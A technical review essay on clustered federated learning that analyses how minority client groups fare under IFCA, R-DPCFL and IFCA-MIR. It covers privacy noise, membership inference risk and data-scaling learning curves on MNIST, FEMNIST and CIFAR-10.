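When groups differ in size, the outcome depends on where the unused model starts. For example, if 30 clients have a best value of 5.5, two have a best value of −5.5, and the models again start at −13 and 0, every client first uses the model at 0. The majority moves that model towards 4.8. Once it passes 2, the model at −13 is closer to the two minority clients' best value, so they switch to it and have a model of their own. If the unused model started at −17, they would never switch, because it would be 11.5 away from their best value and the majority's model is never more than 10.3 away.

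A minority therefore keeps using the majority's model as long as the unused model has a higher loss on the minority's data. With neural networks, this seems likely when the groups' images are related. An untrained network with ten classes is right about one time in ten, and a network trained on the majority will often do better than that on the minority's images. But the majority's network can also make confident mistakes, which raise its loss sharply and could lead the minority to choose the untrained network instead.

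Trying several random starts helps. Ghosh and colleagues counted a trial in their linear simulations as successful if at least one of ten random starts led to accurate models. With real data, someone would have to recognise the successful start without knowing the true groups, and an average over all clients is a poor guide because it barely changes when a few clients are in the wrong cluster.

The user also has to know k. If k is too low, some groups have to share a model, and a small group is a likely candidate because merging it with another adds little to the total loss. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Novel clustered federated learning based on local loss*, criticise IFCA both for needing k in advance and for its sensitivity to starting values. In their method, each client first trains a model of its own for a fixed number of steps. They then measure how much each client's loss changes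 when it swaps its own model for another client's:

d(i, j) = |L_i(w_i) − L_i(w_j)| + |L_j(w_i) − L_j(w_j)|,

where L_i(w_j) is the loss of client j's model on client i's data. A standard clustering method then sorts the clients once, before federated training begins, and some of these methods do not need k. But the distances depend on local-only models, which are poor when clients have little data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, such models were right only about a third of the time.

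Another option is to compare the clients' updates, as Sattler and colleagues do with the angle between gradients. All clients can then start from the same model, so this method doesn't need a good set of starting models, but it becomes unreliable late in training. In the four-client example, suppose the clients have been sorted correctly and the two models have reached −4.5 and 5.5. The clients at −5 and 5 now have the same gradient, 4, although they belong to different groups. Their losses still distinguish them, since the client at −5 has a loss of 1 on its own group's model and 441 on the other.

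*Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) deals with earlier mistakes in grouping clients by comparing every client with every other at each step. Each client sends its model to all the others, which return the gradients of their own data at that model. Since all these gradients refer to the same model, the client can find its group again even after an earlier error. With N clients, this takes on the order of N² exchanges per step, or about 1,000 for 32 clients. According to the paper, a method with only about N exchanges may never recover from early mistakes. The paper's own version with about N exchanges compares running averages of the gradients, which are less noisy.

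Later variants change how clients choose a model. In Jung and colleagues' IFCA-MIR, for instance, clients weigh a privacy risk as well as the loss. Other methods limit the damage from a wrong choice by letting clients contribute to several models or share layers.

### Finding a small group through privacy noise

Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi tested whether clustering finds a small group when the clients' updates are noisy. Each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it. A smaller value of the privacy parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection. In the 2025 study, clients also randomise their choice of model slightly, because that choice reveals something about their data.

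The experiments had 21 clients in four groups of 3, 6, 6 and 6. The researchers rotated each group's images by a different multiple of 90 degrees, and in a further CIFAR-10 test they shifted the labels instead. The three-client minority made up 14% of the clients, a fairly large share compared with two clients out of 32 (6%).

Their algorithm, R-DPCFL, combines the two ways of clustering and uses each where it works best:

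- In the first round, all clients start from the same model and train on all their data at once. The server fits a Gaussian mixture to the updates, which means that it treats them as points from several bell-shaped clouds and estimates the probability that each client belongs to each cloud.
- For the next rounds, the server assigns each client to a cluster at random according to these probabilities.
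- Later, once the models have learned something, clients pick the model with the lowest loss, as in IFCA.

Large batches matter in the first round because they reduce the noise more than they reduce the distance between the clouds' centres. If a client doubles its batch size, the noise variance in each step falls to a quarter and the client takes half as many steps, so the variance of its whole update falls to an eighth. The centres also move closer together, because fewer steps produce smaller updates. Overall, the separation between clouds, measured in standard deviations, grows roughly with the square root of the batch size. Going from batches of 32 to all 6,600 of a client's examples, the figure Malekmohammadi and colleagues use in their illustrations, would make the separation about 14 times as large.

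The server can also use the mixture to judge how confident to be in its grouping. Each pair of groups gets a score, which is the distance between their centres divided by twice the clouds' standard deviation. When the lowest score was above 2, the algorithm almost always found the true groups. If the clouds overlap a lot, the server switches to loss-based choices earlier. When k is unknown, the server tries several values and keeps the one that separates the groups most clearly.

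An earlier version of the work, Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi (2024), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning through Robust Clustering*, reports the minority's accuracy in detail, averaged over three runs. These are the results for rotated images at ε = 5, in percent:

| Method | MNIST, minority | MNIST, other groups | CIFAR-10, minority | CIFAR-10, other groups |
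|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.0 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 34.2 |
| Clustering by updates in every round | 59.0 | 79.2 | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| Clustering by loss, as in IFCA | 79.1 | 91.3 | 31.2 | 36.6 |
| The combined algorithm | 89.3 | 90.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| True groups known from the start | 90.3 | 91.1 | 34.5 | 37.0 |

On MNIST, loss-based clustering gave the other groups almost the same accuracy as they would have had with the true groups, but left the minority 11 points short. The combined algorithm recovered ten of those points. When every client is in the correct cluster (last row), the minority is still 0.8 points behind the other groups on MNIST and 2.5 on CIFAR-10. It has half as much data as each of them and fewer updates over which to average out the noise. In this experiment, the minority lost far more accuracy on MNIST from wrong assignment than from its small size, while on CIFAR-10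 the two effects were similar in size.

Poor clustering can leave a minority with lower accuracy than no clustering. When the server regrouped clients by their updates in every round, the minority's accuracy on MNIST at ε = 5 was five points lower than with the shared model. At ε = 2, which adds more noise, it was 35.1%, compared with 52.5% with the shared model.

The results for loss-based clustering varied widely between runs. On MNIST, the minority's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.9 points at ε = 5 and 17.8 points at ε = 2. At ε = 3 it averaged 88.1%, almost the same as the combined algorithm's 88.2%. The variation would be expected if clustering found the minority in some runs but not in others, though three runs are too few to estimate how often each happens.

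The 2025 study counted how often, in four runs, each method identified the minority as a separate cluster. IFCA did so less often than R-DPCFL, and the minority's accuracy was lower as a result. Four runs are enough to rank the two methods but too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

In the same study, IFCA often failed to recover the groups on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothes), and its average accuracy over all clients was lower than that of local-only training. On CIFAR-10 it found the groups more reliably and had higher average accuracy than local-only training. Wrong assignment was therefore more common on the easier datasets in these experiments. The cause is unclear because the CIFAR-10 model was also much larger, with 11 million parameters compared with about 29,000 in the earlier version's MNIST model.

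The combined algorithm did not always do better for the minority than loss-based clustering. Clustering by loss was easier when the researchers changed the labels of CIFAR-10 instead of rotating its images, because a model trained on another group's labels gets almost every image wrong. At ε = 5, minority accuracy was 32.1% with loss-based clustering and 32.2% with the combined algorithm, compared with 12.9% for the shared model, which is barely above guessing. At ε = 2, loss-based clustering was slightly ahead, at 21.0% to 18.6%, though both figures varied by about five points between runs.

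R-DPCFL is best suited to organisations with large datasets. A client with few examples cannot use a large first batch, so its update is noisier and the clouds of updates overlap more. Malekmohammadi and colleagues found that smaller batches in later rounds can partly make up for this, because they use less of the privacy budget, which allows less noise in the first round. They leave the case of very scarce data to future work.

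## What happened to the minority model on MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10?

Clients can also leave the right cluster on purpose. A model trained on few examples may reveal whose examples they were, so a client worried about this might prefer the majority's model even if it is less accurate. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm* (Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi, October 2025), the workshop version of their study with tilted digits and darkened photographs, adds this choice to IFCA and tests it on MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. When some clients left, the minority's model kept its accuracy on MNIST and FEMNIST but lost a little on CIFAR-10. In the first version of the paper, the researchers attributed this loss to CIFAR-10's need for more data.

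### Signs of overfitting in a small group's model

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in a model's training data. It exploits the tendency of networks to be more confident about examples they were trained on. The attacker first trains imitation models (shadow models) on other data, so the attacker knows which examples each one was trained on. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict from a model's confidence whether an example was in that model's training set.

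Jung and colleagues measure the attack's accuracy by averaging the share of training images and the share of other images that it identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. They attacked IFCA's models on MNIST with 200 clients, some of them in a minority. The image counts below assume 250 images per client, as in their main experiments.

| Minority's share of clients | Images in the minority | Attack accuracy on the minority's model |
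|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 81% |
| 30% | 15,000 | 63% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 52% |

With a 10% minority, the attack was right only 51.5% of the time on the majority's model. An average over all clients would be about 54.5%, which looks almost safe. *PQFed* (2025) defends such averages because exposure varied little between clients in its own tests, but here the average would hide the minority's greater exposure.

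The attack succeeds partly because of overfitting, which means that a model fits its training examples better than new ones of the same kind. According to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), overfitting is enough by itself to make a model vulnerable. The simplest attack shows why. It guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model labels the image correctly, and its accuracy is

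1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

If a model is right on every training image and on 80% of new ones, this attack is right 60% of the time.

To reach 81% in this way, the minority's MNIST model would have to be 62 points more accurate on its training images than on new ones, which is hard to believe for digits. Jung and colleagues' attack uses confidence scores, which can differ between training images and new ones even when the model labels both correctly. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that a large gap between training and test error is sufficient for a successful attack but not necessary. So the 81% is a sign that the minority's model depends heavily on its particular training images, but it does not measure the group's accuracy loss.

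Tobaben and colleagues also studied how exposure changes with the amount of data when a network already trained on other images is fine-tuned. In their simplified model, the attacker's advantage (the rate of correct hits minus the rate of false alarms, at a fixed rate of false alarms) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so four times as many examples halve it. The MNIST accuracies correspond to advantages of 0.62, 0.26 and 0.04, a much steeper decline than the 0.62, 0.36 and 0.28 that a square-root law would give. The two settings differ in several ways, though, and in the MNIST test the number of clients grew along with the number of images. Averaging more separately trained copies may itself reduce overfitting.

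### How clients choose in IFCA-MIR

IFCA-MIR differs from IFCA only in how clients choose a model. The server holds some images of its own: 10,000 for MNIST, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for FEMNIST. Every fifth round, it trains three shadow models and uses them to attack each group model. It sends the models to the clients along with the attack's accuracy on each. Client i then picks the model j with the lowest value of

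α_i × (loss of model j on the client's data) + β_i × (attack accuracy on model j),

where α_i and β_i add up to 1 and the client sets them according to its own priorities. If α_i is 1, this is ordinary IFCA. The client then trains the chosen model on the loss alone, so nothing in the method makes a model harder to attack, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The method also requires clients to trust the server with the attack. If they don't, they can run it themselves at the cost of extra computation.

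A minority client that gives loss and attack accuracy equal weight switches to the majority's model if the extra loss is smaller than the drop in attack accuracy. In the main MNIST experiments, the attack was right on average 76.1% of the time on IFCA's minority model and 52.1% on its majority model, so the client switches if its loss would rise by less than 0.24. With the usual classification loss, a rise of 0.24 means that the model typically assigns about a fifth less probability to the right answer.

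Minority clients whose images look most like the majority's lose the least accuracy by switching to the majority's model, so among equally cautious clients they switch first. The more alike the two groups are, the more clients switch. Each departure also leaves the minority's model with fewer images, which tends to make it easier to attack. The next risk estimate then gives the remaining clients another reason to leave. Majority clients have no such reason to switch to the minority's model, because it usually fits their data worse and is also riskier.

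### Results on the three datasets

The researchers ran two series of experiments, each with five repeats. In the first, they kept the difference between the groups fixed and varied the minority's share of the clients. In the second, they fixed the share at 15% for MNIST and FEMNIST and 20% for CIFAR-10, and varied the difference. The average accuracies in the table combine the majority's and the minority's models.

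| | MNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Images per client | 250 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Clients in a 15% minority | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Images in a 15% minority | 7,500 | 90,000 | 7,500 |
| Images per class in a 15% minority | 750 | about 1,450 | 750 |
| How the groups differ | Rotation | Rotation | Brightness |
| Average accuracy, IFCA | 81.6% | 72.7% | 72.5% |
| Average accuracy, IFCA-MIR | 79.7% | 70.4% | 71.9% |

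The image counts are from before any client changes groups. Average accuracy fell by 1.9 points on MNIST, 2.3 on FEMNIST and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. The majority's accuracy was slightly lower than under IFCA, while the minority's stayed about the same or rose on MNIST and FEMNIST.

On CIFAR-10, the minority's model was slightly less accurate under IFCA-MIR than under IFCA when the minority made up only 15% of the clients. With the minority's share fixed at 20%, its accuracy also dropped as the brightness of the two groups became more similar. Jung and colleagues attribute this second drop to more minority clients moving to the majority's model as the groups became more alike, which left fewer images to train the minority's model. They describe the loss as minimal, but they show the results for each group only as box plots without the underlying numbers, so its exact size is unknown.

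The minority model's steady or rising accuracy on MNIST and FEMNIST does not show that minority clients as a whole kept their accuracy. Jung and colleagues attribute it to the remaining clients' willingness to accept more risk in exchange for accuracy, which implies that the figure leaves out the clients who moved to the majority's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 minority clients get 80% accuracy from their own model. Ten switch to the majority's model and get 74%, and the other 20 now get 81%. The minority's reported accuracy rises by one point, although the average over the original 30 clients falls to 78.7%.

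A client's tolerance for risk also doesn't make its images easier to label, so the researchers' explanation is incomplete. The clients that left may have had the images most similar to the majority's, leaving a more uniform group that a single model fits better. That would raise the accuracy of those that stayed, even with less data. Finding out what happened to the minority as a whole would require following every client that started in it, including those that switched.

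### Fewer privacy violations without safer models

The abstract of the published version claims that IFCA-MIR reduces the risk of membership inference by up to 5.6 times. The figure refers to violations of clients' privacy limits. The researchers gave each client a maximum acceptable attack accuracy, with limits spread evenly between 50% and 80%, and counted a violation whenever the accuracy of the attack on the client's model exceeded this limit.

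Moving clients to the majority's model is enough to reduce this count. On MNIST, the average attack accuracy is 76.1% for the minority's model and 52.1% for the majority's. A client's limit has about an 87% chance of being below the first figure and about a 7% chance of being below the second. A client that switches is therefore much less likely to count as a violation, even though neither model has become any safer.

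The risk rose slightly for the clients who stayed. The attack's average accuracy on the minority's model rose from 76.1% under IFCA to 79.1% under IFCA-MIR on MNIST, from 72.2% to 73.3% on FEMNIST and from 78.5% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10. Such an increase would be expected in a minority model with fewer clients. Jung and colleagues warn that too many departures could reduce the minority's accuracy to an unacceptable level. In the first version of the paper they suggested paying privacy-sensitive minority clients to stay, but in the published version they leave such incentives to future work.

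Zhao, Srewa and Elmalaki (2026), in *FinP*, try to reduce the overfitting itself. They study a related attack that identifies which client a training record came from, and they argue that clients with unusual data are most exposed because their local models overfit. Their method estimates how much each client overfits, adds a penalty to the training of those that overfit most, and gives less weight to updates from the most vulnerable clients when the server combines them. Differences in exposure between clients fell by up to 57%, while the shared model's performance stayed within 1.75% of standard methods. But that performance figure is an overall one, and the clients given less weight are often those with unusual data, who already had little influence. A small group could therefore lose accuracy without the overall figure showing it.

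### Was it a shortage of data on CIFAR-10?

The table supports the researchers' explanation in one respect. A 15% minority starts with 7,500 images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the clients divided 50,000 images evenly in each case. The starting number of images therefore cannot explain why the minority's model performed adequately with fewer images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Photographs of animals and vehicles plausibly require more examples than handwritten digits. The minority on FEMNIST had 12 times as many images, and about twice as many per class, so its good result also fits the explanation.

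But other differences could explain the result. The most important is how many clients left, which the researchers do not report. A darker photograph of a horse still shows the same horse, so the majority's model may have suited the CIFAR-10 minority fairly well. Under the rule that clients followed, this would have encouraged more minority clients to leave. So the CIFAR-10 minority may have lost accuracy because it lost more of its data, rather than because each lost image mattered more.

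The minority group on CIFAR-10 has 15 clients, so each departure removes a fifteenth of its data, compared with a thirtieth on MNIST. The accuracy of such a small group can therefore change noticeably depending on which few clients leave, and five repeats give only a rough idea of how much.

The networks also differed. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, one output layer and about 50,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 network was a VGG, a deeper design whose largest layers have over two million parameters each. A large network trained from scratch can overfit 7,500 images more easily than a small one, so part of the need for data may come from the network rather than the photographs. Using the small network on CIFAR-10 would not be a perfect control, since it might be too simple for the task.

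Changing the minority's share also changes several things at once. A smaller minority has less data, but its model is easier to attack, which drives more clients away, and the majority has more data. The second series is no easier to compare across datasets. For MNIST and FEMNIST, the researchers widened both groups' ranges of angles together, which made the groups differ more but also made each group more varied. For CIFAR-10 they shifted only the majority's range and kept the minority's fixed. (In the published version, the description of the data gives the darker images to the majority, whereas the results give them to the minority, as the first version does throughout.)

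A cleaner test would keep the clients, the network and the shift the same, stop clients from switching, and vary only the number of images. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2026) does part of this. It gives 100 clients random portions of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and caps each client at 50 to 600 images for MNIST and 50 to 500 for CIFAR-10. Because the portions are random, no client belongs to a minority, but a test could apply the same caps to a minority's clients alone.

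The low accuracies are another reason for doubt. IFCA averaged only 81.6% on MNIST in the 2025 study. In 2020, Ghosh and colleagues used a simpler network and reached 94% to 95% on digits rotated by four different angles. Even their local-only models, trained on 200 images each, reached 80.1%. Their experiments had nearly five times as many images, but the majority in the 2025 study still had more than 40,000 in a typical setting, plenty for digits. Something other than the amount of data probably held accuracy down, perhaps too few rounds of training or the way the two models' scores were averaged. The good result on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that 7,500 digits are enough.

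The published version omits the passage on the 15% minority and the explanation that CIFAR-10 needs a larger dataset. It now describes the minority's accuracy as holding or improving on all three datasets. However, its discussion section still cites the same CIFAR-10 chart as evidence that client departures can reduce the minority's accuracy, which contradicts that description. Both versions include the drop at a 20% share, as the groups became more alike. This is the better supported of the two findings, but it concerns the loss of clients and does not isolate the effect of CIFAR-10's difficulty.

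### No comparison with a shared model

All these results compare the minority model trained under IFCA with the one trained under IFCA-MIR. Jung and colleagues did not train a single shared model for all clients, so their study can show what happens when some clients leave a minority's model, but not whether the minority would have been better off without its own model. They also compared the fairness of the two methods only on MNIST and FEMNIST, not on CIFAR-10, where the minority lost accuracy.

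The three researchers base their case for separate models on an earlier study they wrote with two others, *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), which does compare one model with two. Its test with real images had 1,736 users with upright FEMNIST characters and 382 with rotated ones. The task was to tell whether the number assigned to each character was even or odd, but the minority's correct answers were the reverse of the majority's. The same reversal applied in a simulation with 800 majority and 200 minority users, who had ten examples each. Two models left smaller gaps between the groups than one did, on every measure of fairness and at every level of privacy noise.

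Reversing the answers makes it as hard as possible to share a model, because the model has to give opposite answers for the same character depending on which way up it is. The groups in the 2025 study have the same right answers and differ only in the angle or brightness of their images. A shared model could do much better for such a minority, particularly on CIFAR-10, where it could learn from the majority's 42,500 photographs as well as the minority's 7,500.

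## Why would the loss be larger on a harder dataset?

Jung and colleagues could not show whether the CIFAR-10 minority lost accuracy because photographs need more training data than digits, but other researchers have measured how error depends on the amount of data for both. Their results suggest that a shortage of data lowers accuracy by more percentage points on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, though the error on MNIST can grow by just as large a factor.

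### Learning curves

A learning curve gives a model's error on new examples as a function of n, the number of training examples. In many experiments it is close to a power law that levels off:

error(n) = a n^(−b) + c.

The floor c is the error that no amount of data removes, for instance because some labels are wrong or the model is too simple. The constant a sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent b sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error above the floor takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples, which is four times as many if b is 0.5 and about a thousand times if b is 0.1.

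A harder dataset can have a larger a or a smaller b, and the two affect a small group differently. Suppose the floor is zero and the group has r times less data than the full set. Its error is then r^b times as large, whatever the value of a, and in percentage points it loses

(error with the full set) × (r^b − 1).

A higher curve costs the group more points. A flatter curve reduces the cost, because the missing data would not have helped much anyway.

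D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025), in *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves*, trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and found the same scaling laws in all of them. They trace these laws to the size of the network's weights, which grow during training. Test error falls as the weights grow, until the network starts to overfit. With more data, the weights can grow further before that happens. If so, a minority's model should reach its best point earlier than the majority's, and a training schedule tuned on the majority may run too long for the minority.

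The exponents in that study changed with details such as the training algorithm. On tabular data, the exponent seems to depend more on the dataset than on the method. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) compared nine methods on eight datasets with at least 10,000 training rows, and one exponent per dataset fitted almost as well as a separate one for each method. The exponents included 0.16 for cooking times, 0.18 for weather and 0.34 for financial trading data.

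Not every curve has this shape. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), error can fall exponentially when a clear gap separates the classes. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) describes curves on which error rises to a peak and then falls again as the amount of data grows. Extrapolating a curve beyond the measured sample sizes is therefore risky, particularly to the small sizes that matter for minority groups.

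### What makes photographs harder than digits

MNIST digits are grey, centred and on a plain background. CIFAR-10 images vary in colour, texture, background and orientation. *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* gives this variation as the reason they are harder to classify. Two images labelled "bird" may have little else in common.

One way to measure this variety is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the images in a set vary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the true number is far smaller. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In a space of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so if d is large, the tenth-nearest neighbour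 is hardly further away than the first. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate from k neighbours is then

1 / (the average of log(T_k/T_j) for j from 1 to k − 1).

Pope and colleagues averaged the inverses of these estimates over all images and inverted the result. They obtained these dimensions:

| | MNIST | SVHN (photographed house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
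|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from 3 neighbours | 7 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 26 |
| Estimate from 20 neighbours | 13 | 19 | 26 | 23 | 43 |
| Best published accuracy in 2021 | 99.84% | 99.01% | 99.37% | 93.51% | 88.55% |

CIFAR-10 has about twice the dimension of MNIST. The distance from a new image to the most similar of n training images shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension, so extra data reduce it more slowly on CIFAR-10. With dimensions of 13 and 26, cutting 50,000 images to 7,500 increases this distance by about 16% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. Error on CIFAR-10 would therefore fall more slowly as data are added. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) reports this pattern for methods that label a new image by its similarity to the training images. The error of these methods fell as n^(−0.4) on MNIST and n^(−0.1) on CIFAR-10.

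Pope and colleagues also tested whether dimension affects how many examples a network needs. They generated artificial pictures of two dog breeds and controlled how many ways the pictures could vary. Networks needed more pictures to reach a given error when they could vary in more ways, but enlarging the pictures made little difference. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images, which raises their dimension, also increased the number of examples needed. That result is harder to interpret because the noise hides part of the image.

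Dimension is only part of what makes a dataset hard. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy on it is almost six points lower, probably because it has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each. When Pope and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes, datasets with higher dimension were mostly harder to learn, but the order sometimes changed when there were few examples. The ranking by dimension also depends on the estimator. The estimator TwoNN gave MNIST a dimension of 15 and CIFAR-10 only 11, but Pope and colleagues reject it because it was inaccurate on artificial images of known dimension.

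### The cost of cutting 50,000 images to 7,500

In the study by Jung and colleagues, a 15% minority started with 7,500 images, about 6.7 times fewer than the 50,000 in the full training set. With the exponents from Spigler and colleagues, this cut multiplies the error by 2.1 on MNIST and by 1.2 on CIFAR-10. Converting these factors into percentage points requires a starting error for each dataset. *Analytic Learning of Convolutional Neural Network For Pattern Recognition* (2022) reports errors for small convolutional networks of matching design, the best of which had an error of 1.19% on MNIST and 39.5% on CIFAR-10.

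Stronger networks start from a much lower error on CIFAR-10, and their curves seem to be steeper. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020) reports a ten-layer network with an error of 6.6%. No exponent for that network is available, but two studies of similar images suggest a range:

- Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained a deep network on 70% of CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 75.9% on the full set, which implies an exponent of about 0.4.
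- Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, fitted exponents of 0.47 and 0.54 to a deep network trained on four of the CIFAR-10 classes.

Combining these figures gives rough estimates:

| Data and network | Exponent | Error with 50,000 images | Estimated error with 7,500 | Points lost | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 0.4 | 1.19% | 2.54% | 1.35 | 2.1 |
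| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.1 | 39.5% | 47.8% | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, stronger network | 0.4 to 0.5 | 6.6% | 14% to 17% | 7.5 to 10.4 | 2.1 to 2.6 |

Each row takes its starting error from one study and its exponent from another, so the figures show only orders of magnitude. The MNIST row agrees with two direct measurements. In *Not quite unreasonable effectiveness of machine learning algorithms* (2018), a standard deep network reached at least 97% accuracy with 99 of 100 random subsets of 4,200 digits. Ghosh and colleagues' local-only digit models had errors of 36.7% with 50 images and 19.9% with 200, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.44.

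In percentage points, the loss on CIFAR-10 is at least five times the loss on MNIST. As a ratio, the MNIST error doubles, while the CIFAR-10 error grows by a factor of 1.2 to 2.6, depending on the network. Percentage points are the better measure when each mistake matters, because they give the number of extra errors, about 14 per 1,000 images on MNIST and 75 to 104 on CIFAR-10. The ratio is more useful for judging how far a group's model falls short of what the same network could achieve with enough data. A digit reader that makes twice as many mistakes is noticeably worse, even if its accuracy is still above 97%.

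By the same estimates, if a third of the minority's clients left its model, reducing its data from 7,500 images to 5,000, the error would rise by about 0.4 points on MNIST and by two to four points on CIFAR-10. Box plots from five runs could easily hide the first increase and show the second. The pattern that Jung and colleagues reported is therefore roughly what one would expect if losing data reduced accuracy on both datasets, although nobody knows how many clients left.

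### Rare examples

Some images matter far more than others, but a power law treats every example as equally useful. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that a network has to memorise. They measured memorisation as the increase in the network's probability of labelling an image correctly when that image is included in the training set. The influence of a training image on a test image is the increase in the probability of labelling the test image correctly when the training image is included. To estimate both, they trained networks on random 70% subsets of each dataset (4,000 networks for MNIST, 4,000 for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet) and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it.

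They then counted the pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of labelling a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points, and found 35 on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The pairs involved 0.33% of the test images on MNIST, 8.9% on CIFAR-100 and 2.9% on ImageNet, and most of these depended on a single training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike, and both were unusual for their class.

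Removing these influential images from CIFAR-100, at most 1,015 out of 50,000, lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while removing 15,000 random images lowered it by only 3.6 points. The harm to a small group therefore depends on which images it lacks as well as how many. If its 7,500 images were drawn at random from the 50,000, the group would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one example of a variant that occurs ten times in the full set, and about a 39% chance for a variant that occurs three times.

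Feldman and Zhang did not test CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is a harder task than MNIST, and any variant is rarer in it because each class has 500 images, compared with about 6,000 in MNIST. A 15% minority on CIFAR-10 has only 750 images per class, which is closer to CIFAR-100 than to the full CIFAR-10. Rare examples probably matter more to this minority than to one on MNIST, where very few test images depend on a rare training example.

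### A group's own data and everyone else's

So far the estimates assume that a group learns only from its own data. Rolf and colleagues modelled what happens when two groups train a single model together. If group g supplies n_g of the n training examples, its loss is approximately

σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ,

where all the constants may differ between groups. The first term falls as the group supplies more of its own data, and the second falls as anyone supplies more data. The third is a floor. A group that trains separately has n = n_g, so the second term becomes larger. Rolf and colleagues trained models on many mixtures of two groups in five datasets and fitted the constants. These are the results for three of the datasets:

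| Task | Group | σ | p | τ | q | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the object in a photograph travel by air or land? | Animals | 1.9 | 0.47 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| | Vehicles | 1.6 | 0.54 | about 0 | – | 0.001 |
| Is a skin lesion malignant? | Patients aged 55 or over | 0.61 | 0.20 | about 0 | – | about 0 |
| | Patients under 55 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.30 | about 0 |
| How many stars did a book review give? | History books | 0.16 | 0.074 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
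| | Fantasy books | 0.62 | 0.020 | 3.1 | 0.39 | about 0 |

The first task uses birds, horses, planes and cars from CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of animal images from 500 to 5,000 cuts the fitted error on animals from 19.6% to 6.7%, while adding vehicle images makes no difference. That is plausible, since pictures of cars and planes are little help in telling birds from horses. Such a group would lose almost no accuracy by training a separate model. The minority with darkened photographs has more to gain from bright ones, because a bright horse has much in common with a dark one.

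Book reviews are the opposite case. In the fitted model, training on 5,000 history reviews within a pool of 50,000 reviews gives an average error of 0.54 stars, compared with 0.69 for training on the 5,000 history reviews alone. Most of what helps to predict a rating from a history review also appears in fantasy reviews, so training a separate model gives up useful data. The total number of examples also had the larger fitted weight in data on online courses and on personal income.

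Rolf and colleagues warn that these constants are unstable. They simulated collecting a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews and using the fitted model to choose the mixture for 40,000 more. In ten trials, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The model also assumes that more data never hurts, which was false for the skin lesions. Leaving out one study, which supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images and had only benign lesions, raised the ROC-AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on patients from the other studies.

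Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried similar curves and also found them unstable, so they fitted straight lines. They took a trained network and trained it further on a fixed number of examples, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They did this for tasks including coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and toxic comments. The effect of a group's share varied widely. On chest X-rays, the model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the additional training included any of them. On skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the additional training included none of them.

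The distance between the two groups in the network's internal representation of the images predicted how much a group benefited from more data, while the group's rarity in the original training set and the model's initial accuracy on it did not. Alloula and colleagues proved a special case. If the two groups' images of each class have nearly the same distribution in that representation, then changing the mixture of groups used to retrain the last layer can change the accuracy for each group only slightly. Their experiments began with a trained network and kept the total number of examples fixed, so they do not give a group's learning curve when a network is trained from scratch. They suggest that the kind of shift can matter as much as the amount of data. For example, a network that has learned to ignore brightness would need few extra dark photographs, even if the minority group has very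 few.

### Varying the data per client in federated training

The 100-client experiment in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning* varies the number of images per client from 50 up to 500 or 600 on both datasets. With 75 images per client, the whole network has 7,500 images, as many as the 15% minority in the study by Jung and colleagues, but spread over 100 clients instead of 15 or 30. Each client holds out a fifth of its images for validation and testing.

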